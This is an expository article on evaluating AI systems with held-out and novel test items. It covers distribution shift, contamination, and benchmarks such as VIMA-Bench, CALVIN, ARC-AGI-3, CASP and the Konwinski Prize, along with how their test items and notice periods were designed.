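# Testing AI systems on held-out and novel items

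## Held-out items, new items and distribution shift

A held-out test measures an AI system on items that its developers kept out of its training data. An item may be an exam question, a programming task, a video game, an object for a robot arm to grasp or a course for a vehicle to drive. Evaluators hold items back because a system can score well on familiar ones by memorizing the answers, and such a score doesn't show how it will do on new ones. Some evaluators also hide the items from the developers, either until shortly before the test or permanently.

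A held-out item is kept out of training but may still resemble the training items as closely as one photograph of a cat resembles another. A novel item differs from the training items in a way that the evaluator has chosen and can state, such as being a drawing instead of a photograph. A high score on unseen photographs does not establish whether a system will also do well on drawings.

### The train/test split

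The practice of holding items back spread through American government funding. AI researchers of the 1960s promised translation and object recognition within months or years but did not deliver, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one of their main funders, had trouble telling whether the field had progressed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the remedy DARPA adopted in the late 1980s, which was to set concrete problems, publish data for building solutions, and score the results on data the builders had not seen. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech first released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had separate training and test portions, according to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021). Researchers who at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

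Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. A developer collects examples, each an input paired with its right answer, and divides them at random. In MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, the input is a small grey image and the answer is a digit from zero to nine. The developer may do anything at all with the training portion and leaves the test portion alone until the system is finished. The score is then the average error over the $n$ test items,

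$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right),$$

where $f$ is the system, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its right answer, and $\ell$ a penalty, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The developer really wants a different quantity, the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, which is the average over all the inputs that the same source would ever produce. Pollsters face the same problem when they question a thousand voters to learn about millions. Once the system is fixed, estimating its error is no harder in principle than estimating any other average, as *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out. Training items cannot serve for this, because the developer shaped the system to fit them.

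Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the average error over the test items is a sound estimate of the expected error. First, the test items must have had no influence on the system. Second, they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, meaning a process that produces inputs and answers with fixed probabilities. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Third, there must be enough test items for chance variation to average out. A random split also makes the training and test items identically distributed, so they differ only by chance.

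These conditions require the test items to resemble the future inputs that the developer cares about, but not necessarily the training items. An evaluator can therefore draw test items from a process quite unlike the one that produced the training data and still get a valid estimate, though only for inputs from that new process.

When a random split draws training and test items from one distribution, every correlation that held in training also holds in the test, whether or not it reflects a cause. A system that relies on an accident of the data collection will therefore get full marks. This weakness follows from an observation in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) by Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, most of whom work for Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests.

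*Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a self-driving car company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to look for that texture. The chapter doesn't name the company or give figures, so the example is more an illustration than evidence, but it shows how a test item can be held out without being novel in any respect that matters.

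### Changes in the inputs and changes in the rule

The road and the game engine produced images by different processes, a difference called a distribution shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines this generally as any change between two data-generating processes in the joint probability of inputs $X$ and answers $Y$, so that $P_{old}(X,Y) \neq P_{new}(X,Y)$. Because $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, the change can be in the inputs, in the rule linking inputs to right answers, or in both.

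Suppose a developer trains a system to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and an evaluator then tests it on cartoons. Statisticians call this covariate shift, because the inputs have changed but the rule for labeling them has not. A cartoon cat still counts as a cat. If the evaluator goes back to photographs from the original collection but wants the white animals separated from the black ones, only the rule has changed, which makes it a concept shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives both examples, as well as a more realistic case of concept shift in which Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the right word for a given drink depends on where the data come from.

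A fair test of a new rule has to give the system some way to find the rule, such as instructions or a few worked examples. If the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change, so that every "cat" is now a "dog", no system can detect the change from the inputs. Without instructions or examples, the system is certain to fail, and the tester learns nothing from the failure.

An item can also be new in one respect and familiar in all the others. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics research, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) report an example from a suite of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. A single-camera version of the robot-control model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 95.3% of attempts under standard conditions, but in only 16.8% when the testers altered the camera's view. This drop is very little evidence of how the model would cope with unfamiliar objects. Gao and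 colleagues also warn that a system that withstands each change separately may fail when several are combined. They want testers to state what changes, by how much, and what the training had already covered.

### What the developer has foreseen

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which also introduced the ARC puzzles, argued that novelty must be judged against the developer's experience as well as the system's. He distinguishes "system-centric generalization", the ability to handle situations new to the system, from "developer-aware generalization", the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developer. The stricter notion amounts to treating the developer as part of the system.

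Chollet argues that developers can solve a type of problem themselves and write the solution into the program. In the 1960s, for example, a researcher named Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in human intelligence tests. In Chollet's view, the developers in such cases have solved the test problems, not the machine. He had a similar complaint about CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, which test learning systems on video-game levels they have never played. These levels are only "new samples from a known distribution", and a developer can prepare for that distribution as thoroughly as for any other.

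Chollet also ranks generalisation by how far it reaches:

| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty in them | A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every position |
| Local | New cases from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks | An image classifier that tells unseen cats from unseen dogs |
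| Broad | A wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that walks into a random kitchen and makes coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

On this scale, a random train/test split measures local generalisation. In 2019, Chollet thought that machine learning researchers had worked only on this level since the 1950s, and that arguably no system had yet reached the broad level. The definitions do not depend on that judgement.

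"Wide category" and "abstract features" have no defined measure, so two evaluators could place the same test at different levels of generalisation. Developer-aware generalisation also assumes that someone can establish what the system and its developer have encountered. This is easy for a hand-written program and a small set of practice images. It is much harder for a language model with more training text than any person could read, because the model may have been trained on an item that none of its developers ever saw.

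Researchers also use the same terms differently. Chollet uses "robustness" as another name for local generalisation. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report for the US Department of Defense, uses it for nearly the opposite, the ability to maintain performance as the test data move away from the training data. The report reserves "generalization" for new data from the same distribution. A claim that a system generalises therefore means little unless the person making it specifies from what and to what.

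### How similar is too similar?

Sculley and colleagues build on Chollet to propose novelty-based evaluation for generative AI, in which no test item may be too similar to anything used in the system's training or development. In an i.i.d. evaluation, by contrast, the tester draws training and test items from the same distribution and accepts that some will be very similar. They start from the fact that mathematics problems, riddles and coding tasks are usually hard to solve, but their answers are easy to check. Once a test-taker knows the answer to a problem, that problem and others very like it are of little further use as tests.

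The proposal holds "for some definition of *similar* and some measure of *too close*", but it includes neither. Changing the names and numbers in an arithmetic word problem produces an item with new wording but the same method of solution. A tester who wants to call that item novel can do so by choosing to measure similarity by wording.

For images, Brown and colleagues suggest measuring distance by the angle through which the tester has rotated a picture, or by the Euclidean distance between the pixel values of two pictures. For whole data sets, they suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, or a scale drawn up by experts in the subject. The tester then plots performance against distance and prefers the system whose performance falls gently as distance increases. This avoids having to set a cut-off for what is too close,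 but the tester still has to decide what distance means.

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measure how new a language model's writing is. They search the model's training corpus for passages of similar meaning, rank the matches at several lengths, and calibrate the scores against a human reference. The same search could presumably screen test items, but it requires the training corpus, which outside testers of commercial models usually do not have.

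Without access to a model's training corpus, researchers must partly guess whether a test item is new to it. Gao and colleagues note that even an "unseen cup" may resemble something in the original training data of a robot's underlying model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem, but only for a toy language model, which it trains from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes. The experiment then puts one typo into each of a chosen share of the words in the test stories. The typos are new to the model, and the share of misspelled words measures the size of the shift.

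Novelty-based evaluation also makes it harder to say what population a score describes. An i.i.d. score estimates performance on more items from the same distribution as the training data, but items chosen for being unlike the training data do not come with a defined population. If the tester makes them by a fixed procedure and samples the results at random, the score estimates performance on further items made by that procedure. Concluding that the system copes with new things in general requires a further assumption, and Freiesleben and Zezulka insist that anyone who draws this conclusion state the assumption and provide evidence for it.

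Sculley and colleagues call the i.i.d. framework "broken beyond repair" for generative AI, partly because each reply in a long chat depends on the replies before it. That seems too strong, because a tester can treat a whole conversation as one item, and the sampling argument works for any process that produces items. But the training distribution is no longer an interesting one to sample from.

### Leakage, contamination and adaptive overfitting

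Leakage occurs when information about the test items reaches the system or its developers before the test. In one Kaggle contest on radio-telescope signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so competitors could predict the answers from the file timestamps.

Contamination is a form of leakage in which the training data include test items or near copies of them. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tried showed detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test sets.

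Adaptive overfitting is a rise in scores caused by developers choosing among versions of a system by their results on the same test items. It can happen even if no developer looks at an item. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) checked for it in over a hundred Kaggle contests by comparing how teams ranked on items they could try repeatedly with how they ranked on items used once. Sculley and colleagues, who say they were surprised, describe the ranking on the reused items as a remarkably good guide to the final one.

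### The decisions a tester faces

Testing how a system handles inputs it was not prepared for requires five decisions, and the earlier ones limit the later ones.

1. **What must be new.** The tester names the respects in which the test items will differ from what the system and its developers have met, and holds the rest steady. For some purposes unseen items of a familiar kind are enough.
2. **When the developers first see the items.** The time between that first sight and the test is the notice period. It can be months, or a short spell before the run, as in Amazon's 2017 contest for robots that pick objects, or nothing at all. The tester also decides whether developers may go on changing the system during that time or must hand over a frozen one.
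3. **How to keep the items secret.** Brown and colleagues count a test set as spent once a developer has received it, even if only to report a score. They advise using a completely new set at the next test. Alternatively, the evaluator can require the developer to deliver the system and run it without sharing the items, which leaves the set fit for reuse.
4. **How many items to use and how many attempts to allow.** With few items, luck has a large say in the score. With many attempts, adaptive overfitting becomes possible.
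5. **How to read a drop in the score.** A system that does worse on the new items may have been thrown by what was new about them, or the items may simply have been harder. To tell these apart the tester needs comparison items, and has to plan for them before the test.

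## Deciding what must be new and making the items

What must be new in a test depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Suppose a company says its robot arm can clear a table. If the company means the table in its own showroom, a tester only has to put the usual dishes in new places. If it means tables in customers' homes, the tester needs dishes the robot has never handled. If it means the robot can learn household chores in general, the tester needs new chores.

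Most claims call for one of five kinds of change:

| What is new | Example for the table-clearing robot | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | A familiar cup in an unfamiliar spot | The robot can repeat a learned job despite small variations |
| The category | A gravy boat, when training included only cups and plates | It can do the job with kinds of object it has not met |
| The combination | A familiar cup on a familiar tray, never paired in training | It can recombine things it learned separately |
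| The task | Sorting the dishes by size, when training covered only clearing | It can work out a new job |
| The format | Orders in the form of a silent video instead of a sentence | Its skill does not depend on how people present the job |

The change must also affect the skill being claimed. Gao and colleagues point out in their robotics survey that recognising a new cup does not tell a robot how to grip it. Pointing correctly at unfamiliar cups is therefore not evidence that a robot can pick them up.

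*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) offers a finer scheme. It starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classifies every change to it. A change is visual if the robot's first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. Repainting the table is purely visual, while asking for "the orange object" instead of the carrot is purely semantic. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini is all three. The taxonomy lists 22 axes within these categories, including camera position, surface height and object weight.

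The taxonomy focuses on one change at a time. Going from "pick up plate" to "push the cup" changes both the object and the action, so if the robot failed, a tester could not tell which change caused it. Testing changes separately requires more trials. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues ran more than 1,600 on real robots to cover 14 axes.

### VIMA-Bench: four declared levels

VIMA-Bench is a simulated tabletop with a robot arm, and its prompts mix words with pictures, as in "put this into that" with an image for each object. Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *VIMA*, wrote 17 tasks for it, trained models on 13 and kept four back. They also kept back some objects and surface textures. Their four test levels state exactly what is new:

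1. The robot has seen the prompt in training, but the objects lie in different places.
2. The objects and textures are all familiar, but they appear in new combinations.
3. Some objects and textures are new.
4. The task is new, and so is the wording of the prompt.

An item's distance from the training data and its difficulty are separate properties, and a tester has to measure both. Jiang and colleagues describe each level as "strictly harder than the previous one", because each departs further from the training data, but their results do not support this. Their largest model succeeded in 81.5% of trials at both of the first two levels, 78.7% at the third and 48.6% at the fourth. A model less than half that size did better with new objects (81.9%) than with familiar ones in new places (79.3%).

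The fourth level is also less novel than its name suggests. One of its tasks combines two trained tasks, learning a made-up adjective and learning a made-up noun. In another, the robot must sweep objects into a zone without touching a line, after training on the same sweep without crossing the line. Succeeding at these is closer to recombining trained tasks than to working out a new job. The level's four tasks may also be harder than the other 13 for reasons unrelated to novelty. Training a second model on them would show how hard they are once familiar.

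Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, tested four model designs of their own on the same levels, then replaced the words of each prompt with random ones and left the pictures alone. One of the better models succeeded in 82.7% of first-level trials with proper instructions and 56.7% with random words. It could evidently guess much of what to do from the pictures and the objects on the table. Testers can therefore learn little about whether a model understands language by using new wording in such a test. They should check that the model needs the words before declaring them new.

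### CALVIN: an unseen room with familiar contents

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021), another simulated benchmark, varies the surroundings. It has four versions of a desk, labelled A to D, each with a sliding door, a drawer, a button, a switch and three coloured blocks. The textures and the positions of the fixed parts differ between versions, but the robot, the desk and the main camera stay in place, and the same 34 tasks are possible in all four. In the hardest split, a model trains in A, B and C and must then follow instructions in D that are worded differently from those in training.

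Mees and colleagues present this as a step toward robots that can apply abstract concepts to "unseen entities". They also say that every element of environment D appears in the training environments, but in different places. Results on this split therefore support a claim about how robots handle familiar furniture when its position and appearance change. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a study of robot-control models, says the environments differ mainly in colour.

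The choice of comparison matters as much as the split. With images from the fixed camera alone, the baseline model of Mees and colleagues succeeded in 53.9% of single tasks in room D when it trained only there, and in 38.6% when it trained in A, B and C. The same model scored only 35.6% after training in all four rooms, so in this set-up the 15-point drop came from training on several rooms, not from holding out D. With three other sets of sensors, holding out D did lower the score, by 4 to 12 points. Mees and colleagues could separate the two effects only because they had planned the run with all four rooms.

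Models have since come close to the maximum score on this test. In its long version, a model receives five instructions in a row, and the 2021 baseline never completed all five in the unseen room. *Chain of World* (2026) reports an average of 4.211 instructions completed in that room, against 4.473 after training in all four rooms. This is good evidence that a model can cope with new colours and positions, but it doesn't show whether a model can cope with new objects, because CALVIN has none.

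### Three ways to make items

Generating items with a program takes the least work per item. VIMA-Bench produces thousands of items from 17 templates, and a script with access to the simulator's internal state can solve each one. The script's solutions show that the items are solvable and serve as training demonstrations, 50,000 for each trained task. Nearly all the work goes into writing the templates and the simulator.

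Templates limit how much the items can vary, a weakness Chollet also criticised in video-game levels, so a developer can produce any number of similar items for practice. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how this works for the earlier ARC puzzles, which the foundation also maintains. A developer asks a model to write similar puzzles, has it solve them, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the cycle, perhaps for millions of puzzles. Even if the test items stay secret, the model will have practised on very similar ones.

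The foundation believes that this has happened, whether accidentally or deliberately. It cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colours that ARC assigns to numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The trace is convincing evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, which is widely available online, but it doesn't show that anyone had trained the model on generated puzzles.

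Collecting items from the world gives a tester variety that no template writer would think of. With robots, however, Gao and colleagues note that real attempts take time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and a failed attempt may break the object or leave the robot unable to continue. The tester also loses control over what the collection contains. Mees and colleagues had three people steer CALVIN's simulated arm freely for 24 hours to gather training data. Some tasks turned up less often than others, especially those that depend on an earlier step, such as unstacking blocks, which someone must first have stacked. Test items gathered this way would include too few of the same tasks.

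Real settings are also hard to reproduce. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues note that some testers try to rebuild a scene from somebody else's training data and then vary it, and may introduce unintended differences. With text and software, a model may already have been trained on whatever the tester finds, so some testers collect only items that appeared after a set date.

The remaining method is to pay experts to write new items. Experts can aim for a particular kind of novelty and avoid anything already published, but they are slow, and they judge novelty by what they have seen themselves, which differs from what a model was trained on. They can also badly misjudge difficulty, so someone else has to try the items. ARC-AGI-3 is a well-documented example.

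### How the ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based video games, which the foundation calls environments. Each shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and comes without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The format is also new, since the earlier ARC tests were static puzzles with worked examples.

The foundation had to set up a game studio. Its president, Gregory Kamradt, says in the Push to Talk interview *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the work took eleven developers. They started with Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it far too slow for such simple games and wrote their own in Python. Halfway through, the foundation changed to variable pay and dismissed developers who did not work out. Coming up with ideas for games was often harder than programming them.

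Each game went through four stages:

1. **Specification.** A developer described the idea in about half a page, and the team criticised it before anyone wrote code.
2. **Internal.** The developer built a prototype and colleagues played it.
3. **External.** People who had never seen the game tried it. If it proved too hard, it went back to the developer.
4. **Done.** The finished game was ready for one of the public or private sets.

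The design rules excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". Games could rely only on basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and purposeful behaviour. Every game needed several mechanics and at least six levels, with an easy first level as a tutorial and later levels that combined what the player had learned.

#### The novelty check

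To judge whether two games were really different, the developers asked how much a solution to one would help with the other. Let $L(A)$ and $L(B)$ be the lengths of two programs that solve games $A$ and $B$ separately, and $L(A,B)$ the length of a single program that solves both. The games are probably too similar if the joint program is at least 50% shorter than the other two together:

$$L(A,B) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(L(A)+L(B)\bigr).$$

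The check would detect two games that have different colours and shapes but the same underlying rules, because one solution would work for both.

The threshold is lenient, though. Suppose each game takes 200 lines to solve and the two solutions have 160 lines in common. The joint program then needs 240 lines, which is 40% less than 400, and the pair passes even though four-fifths of each solution is the same. If every program were as short as possible, almost no pair could fail. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so it cannot be shorter than the longer of the two separate programs, which is at least half their sum. Programs that people write are somewhat longer than they need to be, so the check can catch a few more pairs, but it mainly guards against near-duplicates.

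It also compares the foundation's games only with one another. The design rules require the games to be novel relative to existing video games too, but the foundation describes no comparable measurement for that. Kamradt recalls that in early trials language models often misidentified the games as Battleships or Pac-Man, so a game can evidently prompt associations that its designers were trying to avoid.

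#### The ceiling on lucky wins

A game that a player can win by pressing buttons at random is useless as a test. The foundation first ran random play for up to 50,000 steps to catch games winnable by accident, then for a million steps to confirm that random play won no level beyond the tutorial. It also mapped each level as a graph, with a node for every game state and an arrow for every possible action, and used the graph to calculate or bound the chance that random play would win, which could be at most 1 in 10,000.

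Tutorial levels could exceed the ceiling on random play's success rate. Random play completes the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts, about 28 times the ceiling. The foundation accepts this because the first level is there to teach the controls, and it gives that level the least weight in the score.

Testing an item against random play is a weak check, however. In a preview contest that the foundation held in summer 2025, the two leading entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning sequence, and the better one scored 12.58%. A program that records where it has been can get through levels that random play almost never solves. A tester who wants items that such a program can't solve should run one on each item before accepting it.

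#### The human trial

The foundation tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco, three days a week. Participants came for 90 minutes, had one attempt at each game and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they finished. The foundation planned for ten people per game and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level independently. When a game did not meet this standard, the developers watched recordings to see where people got stuck.

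In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and about a third of those games are in the final sets. If each person came once, the attendance fees alone totaled between $56,000 and $68,000.

The foundation concludes from these trials that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means only that at least one person solved each game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across all the public games, players completed 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

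The two-in-ten rule also lets through some very hard games. If a fraction $p$ of the public can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten players do so is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}-10p(1-p)^{9}.$$

A game that one person in ten can solve has a 26% chance of passing, and a revised game can be tested again. The rule is enough to show that an item can be solved, but a tester who wants to call an item easy for humans needs a stricter rule.

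### Harder and different at the same time

The foundation put 25 games in the public set and 110 in the private ones. It gave the private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games, so that practicing on the public set or imitations of it would help only a little. It had learned from its earlier puzzles, whose public and private items were too much alike, that secrecy was not enough. But it also made the private games considerably harder for both people and AI.

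Each choice is reasonable, but together they spoil the comparison between the sets. If a system solves 60% of the public games and 30% of the private ones, either the change in the kind of game or the added difficulty could explain the drop.

Human results on both sets could separate these explanations. The people in the trials met every game for the first time, so any difference in their success between the public and private games reflects difficulty rather than familiarity. They succeeded in 42% of their plays on the public games. If they succeeded in 21% on the private ones, their success halved as the system's did, and difficulty alone could account for the system's drop. If they succeeded in 42% there too, difficulty for humans would explain none of that drop.

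The official score already partly corrects for this, because it compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took. But the human figure comes only from people who completed the level, so a level that eight out of ten players failed can count the same as one that everyone completed.

The foundation has sensibly released recordings of human play for the public games only, since a recording of a private game would reveal its contents. Average human success rates for the private sets would let outsiders compare their difficulty with that of the public games without revealing anything about any single game. Correcting for difficulty this way assumes that what makes a game hard for people also makes it hard for machines, which is only roughly true. A safer design would avoid the problem by including private games of the new kind that people find no harder than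 the public ones.

### A worked example: software the agent has never seen

Suppose a developer claims that its AI agent, which operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, "can use software it has never seen". A tester would first have to make this claim more precise. "Use" could mean completing office tasks that take a person five to ten minutes, and "software" could mean desktop programs with English menus. The program itself must then be new to the agent. A new document in a well-known spreadsheet program would only be a new instance.

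Published programs are poor test material because the agent's model may have been trained on their manuals and screenshots. Even a program released last week probably resembles its competitors. The tester therefore pays developers to write some programs from scratch and uses templates to generate several tasks for each. Templates cost little, and they don't weaken the test if the programs themselves are new.

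To see how far the agent's ability extends, the tester prepares four sets:

| Set | Program | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A well-known spreadsheet program | Ordinary spreadsheet work |
| B | The same program with new colours and rearranged menus | The same as in A |
| C | A newly written spreadsheet program with its own commands | The same as in A |
| D | A newly written program for an invented job, with operations no existing program has | New tasks that people find about as hard as those in A |

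An agent that does well on A and B but badly on C has learned to use one program, even when its menus move. An agent that does well on C but badly on D can apply what it knows about spreadsheets to a new spreadsheet program. Only D tests whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar kind of program, so only a good result on D supports the broad form of the claim.

Before using the items, the tester checks them in four ways:

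- **Similarity.** Can one script, with small changes, complete tasks in two of the new programs? If so, one of them should go. The tester should set the limit on shared code well below the one for ARC-AGI-3, and should also ask experienced office workers which existing program each new one reminds them of.
- **Luck.** How often does random clicking complete a task, and how often does a simple script that opens every menu in turn?
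- **Instructions.** Does the agent still succeed when the request is nonsense? Then the screen is giving the task away, as the pictures did in VIMA-Bench.
- **People.** Can ten people who have never seen the program complete the task? If the tester requires five successes, a task that one person in five can do has only a 3% chance of getting through, against 62% under the two-in-ten rule. A task that seven in ten can do will pass 95% of the time.

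The human trial has to cover all four sets, with different people on A, B and C, because people find a task easier the second time. For A, the tester should also record who already knows the program, because those people are in the agent's position. The results from people new to the program show whether the tasks in D are no harder than those in A. If the tasks in D are harder, the tester revises them before the agent sees any.

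A single team of programmers will have its own habits, such as where it puts the settings or how it words an error message, and an agent may learn these over a series of programs. The tester can reduce the problem by hiring a second team for half of set D. Even then, a high score supports only the claim that the agent can do short office tasks in unfamiliar desktop programs with English menus, written by programmers like these, which is narrower than the developer's claim.

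## Choosing when developers first see the items

The tester in the last example has four sets of office tasks ready. If the agent's developers see the new programs a month before the test, they can build copies and train the agent on them. With an hour's notice, they can add some hints to the agent's instructions. With no notice, the agent has to rely on what it already has. The amount of notice therefore changes what the scores measure, even when the tasks are the same.

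What can change during the notice period matters more than its length. If the developers may no longer change the system and it keeps nothing from one item to the next, the test measures a frozen system. If the system may study the new items on its own, the test measures how well it learns. If the developers may also work on it, the score reflects both the team and its system, as in Amazon's 2017 picking contest, where teams had 45 minutes with the new objects.

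### Two hours with a route file

DARPA held two races for driverless vehicles, its Grand Challenges, in the Mojave Desert in 2004 and 2005. The teams had months to practise on desert tracks but did not know the course. About two hours before the start, DARPA gave them a file of map coordinates marking the route, with the width of the permitted corridor and a speed limit for each stretch. Once a vehicle had set off, its team could not help it.

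With the file, the vehicles did not have to find a route, but it contained nothing about the rocks and ruts along the way. A group of people at Carnegie Mellon University used the two hours to go over the route on maps and aerial images and adjust the planned path and speeds. Stanford University's team instead ran a program that smoothed the route, and left most of the rest to the car's sensors.

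Stanford's car, Stanley, won the 2005 race in just under seven hours, and Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles finished within about 20 minutes of it. A team of human planners contributed to Carnegie Mellon's times, so the race doesn't show how its vehicles would have done with only the raw file. DARPA could have found out by holding the file back until the vehicles were on the start line. In another programme it went further and had officials run the teams' code on unseen ground.

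In 2004 the best vehicle covered about seven of 142 miles, while in 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The notice period was the same in both years, so extra preparation time on the day cannot explain the improvement. By 2005 the teams had worked on their vehicles for another year and a half, although the course had also changed.

### A start clock for an unknown game

In General Game Playing, a contest that Stanford researchers launched in 2005, only the program, not its developers, gets time to prepare. A game manager, which is also a program, sends each player the complete rules of a game in a logical language. The rules define the starting position, the legal moves, the effect of each move and the result for each player. The manager also sends a start clock, which is the number of seconds until play begins, and a play clock, which is the number of seconds allowed for each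 move. The organisers can replace words such as "king" with nonsense so that a program cannot recognise a game by its vocabulary.

During the start clock, a program can turn the rules into faster code, search for symmetries or play practice games against itself. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 mainly by simulation, a method that needs no knowledge of any particular game. It played out many games from the current position, choosing moves almost at random at first and then increasingly favouring those that had turned out well.

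This generality also limits what a win shows. In the early contests, every game was finite, had no dice or hidden cards, and had its rules written in the same language. Developers could anticipate these features and build a strong general search for them, even without knowing which game would be played. The games were therefore only partly new to the developers in Chollet's sense. ARC-AGI-3 lets developers anticipate less because it doesn't give players the rules.

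A tester could learn more by running the same games with two different start clocks. If a program plays no better after ten minutes of preparation than after ten seconds, it gains little from studying the rules. Its strength probably comes from what its developers built and from the search it does between moves.

### Answers that nobody has published

Developers can safely see the questions early if they can't get the answers. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) have asked laboratories for proteins whose three-dimensional structure they have just worked out or soon will. The organisers publish only each protein's amino acid sequence. Entrants predict the structure, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structure. Even when a laboratory knows the structure before the deadline, entrants can't look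 it up or train on it because the laboratory hasn't published it.

CASP has used two notice periods for the same proteins. Automatic servers have had 72 hours to return a prediction without human help, while expert groups have had about three weeks. The gap between their scores may not measure the value of human judgement, because expert groups could see the servers' predictions before submitting their own. A group that was only good at picking the best server prediction would also have scored higher than the servers.

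In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how closely a predicted protein structure matches the real one. DeepMind entered it as an expert group and intervened manually on a few proteins. Strictly speaking, the score therefore reflects the combined work of the team and the program, but AlphaFold 2's lead was so large that this hardly affects the conclusion.

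In a related contest, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), entrants predict what proteins do, and nobody knows the answers at the deadline. For the first round, in 2010 and 2011, the organisers published about 48,000 sequences, collected the predictions, and waited most of a year while biologists elsewhere continued their experiments. By then 866 of the proteins had newly confirmed functions, and the organisers scored the predictions on those proteins.

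No one could have leaked those answers, but the organisers could not control which proteins ended up in the test. Biologists prefer to study proteins that already interest them, for instance because of a link to a disease, so the 866 were not a random sample of the 48,000. The records are also incomplete, so a correct prediction counts as wrong if no laboratory has yet looked for that function.

### The Konwinski Prize: issues from after the deadline

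The Konwinski Prize tested AI systems on questions that did not exist when the developers submitted their systems. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, set up the contest on Kaggle for systems that repair programs. Each test item is an issue from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The system has to change the project's code to fix the fault. SWE-bench, the best-known test of this kind, sets the same task but uses a fixed, public set of issues.

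Konwinski (2025) explains in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that the organisers began collecting the test set only after submissions had closed, with 616 teams entered. He promised a million dollars to the first open-source AI to pass 90%. The press report *A new AI coding challenge just published its first results* gives the deadline as 12 March 2025 and adds that the organisers used only issues flagged after that date. They ran the systems offline with limited computing power, and the top score was 7.5%.

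At that time the best systems scored around 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench issues that people had checked. The tenfold gap might suggest that models had mostly memorised SWE-bench, and there is some evidence of memorisation. Prathifkumar (2025) describes an experiment in which Liang and colleagues gave models only the text of SWE-bench issues and asked which files contained the fault. OpenAI's o3 was right 76% of the time. However, an issue may name a file, and a model can learn how a popular project is organised without having seen the repair.

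The Konwinski Prize score cannot show how much of the gap comes from memorisation. The strongest commercial models could not take part because the systems ran offline, and the new issues may have been harder. The organisers could separate these effects by running the same frozen entries on issues collected in the same way but dating from before the models' training ended. If the best entry scored about 8% on those too, the newness of the issues would explain very little of the gap.

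Freezing a system early also means that its score is out of date when it is published. Konwinski planned to announce the first prizes on 11 June, 13 weeks after the deadline. He also wrote that work on the next phase had already begun. However, the known scores are from round one and measure what small teams could do with open models in early 2025.

### New problems for each mathematics contest

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets founded in 2023, also scores frozen systems, but on problems that already exist at the deadline. For each contest, mathematicians write new problems with whole-number answers, which a program can mark. The first two contests had 110 problems each. The organisers published ten as examples, let entrants test their systems repeatedly on another 50 without seeing them, and used the last 50 to decide the ranking. Kaggle ran the entries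 on its own machines without internet access.

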